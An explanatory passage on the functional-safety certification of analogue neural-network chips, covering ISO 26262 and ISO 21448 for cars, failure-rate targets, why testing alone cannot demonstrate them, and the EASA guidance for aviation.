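Electronic parts vary, and engineers normally deal with this by setting tolerances. For a simple amplifier, they can calculate the worst output that any permitted combination of parts could produce. For a neural network, this worst-case calculation may rule out the whole design, because some combinations of small weight errors, like those Yan and colleagues found, are disastrous but would practically never occur by chance.

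ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for cars, covers hazards caused by faults. A device that breaks and becomes stuck clearly has a fault, but one whose programming error is within its specification does not, even if the error contributes to a wrong answer. That case is closer to a camera that works properly but can't see through fog, which falls under a separate standard, ISO 21448. A manufacturer would need to cover both cases, since a stuck device could be harmless on most chips but dangerous on one whose other errors happened to shift the output in the same direction.

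For the most safety-critical functions, ISO 26262 sets a target of fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous random hardware failures per hour. If an assessor counted wrong answers caused by noise as such failures, testing alone could not show that a chip met the target. Even with no failures, reaching 95% confidence would take about 300 million hours of testing, or 34 years with 1,000 chips running continuously. The manufacturer would have to rely on proofs, calculations and an independent backup. A second analogue chip with the same weights would be a weak backup, because it shares the first chip's training and may react to heat in the same way.

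Under the standard, the car should also detect a dangerous fault and reach a safe state before the fault causes harm, which for braking may mean within a fraction of a second. The daily test images in the earlier monitoring schedule would catch such a fault far too late. A checksum column can test every multiplication, but it misses errors smaller than the chip's normal noise.

Aviation rules are stricter still. Aircraft designers generally have to show that a catastrophic failure is extremely improbable, which usually means less than once in a billion flight hours. The 2024 guidance on machine learning from the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, covers only models that stop learning before approval, which excludes a chip that keeps learning in flight. A chip loaded from a fixed file could fit that approach if its developer can show that drift and recalibration stay within approved limits.
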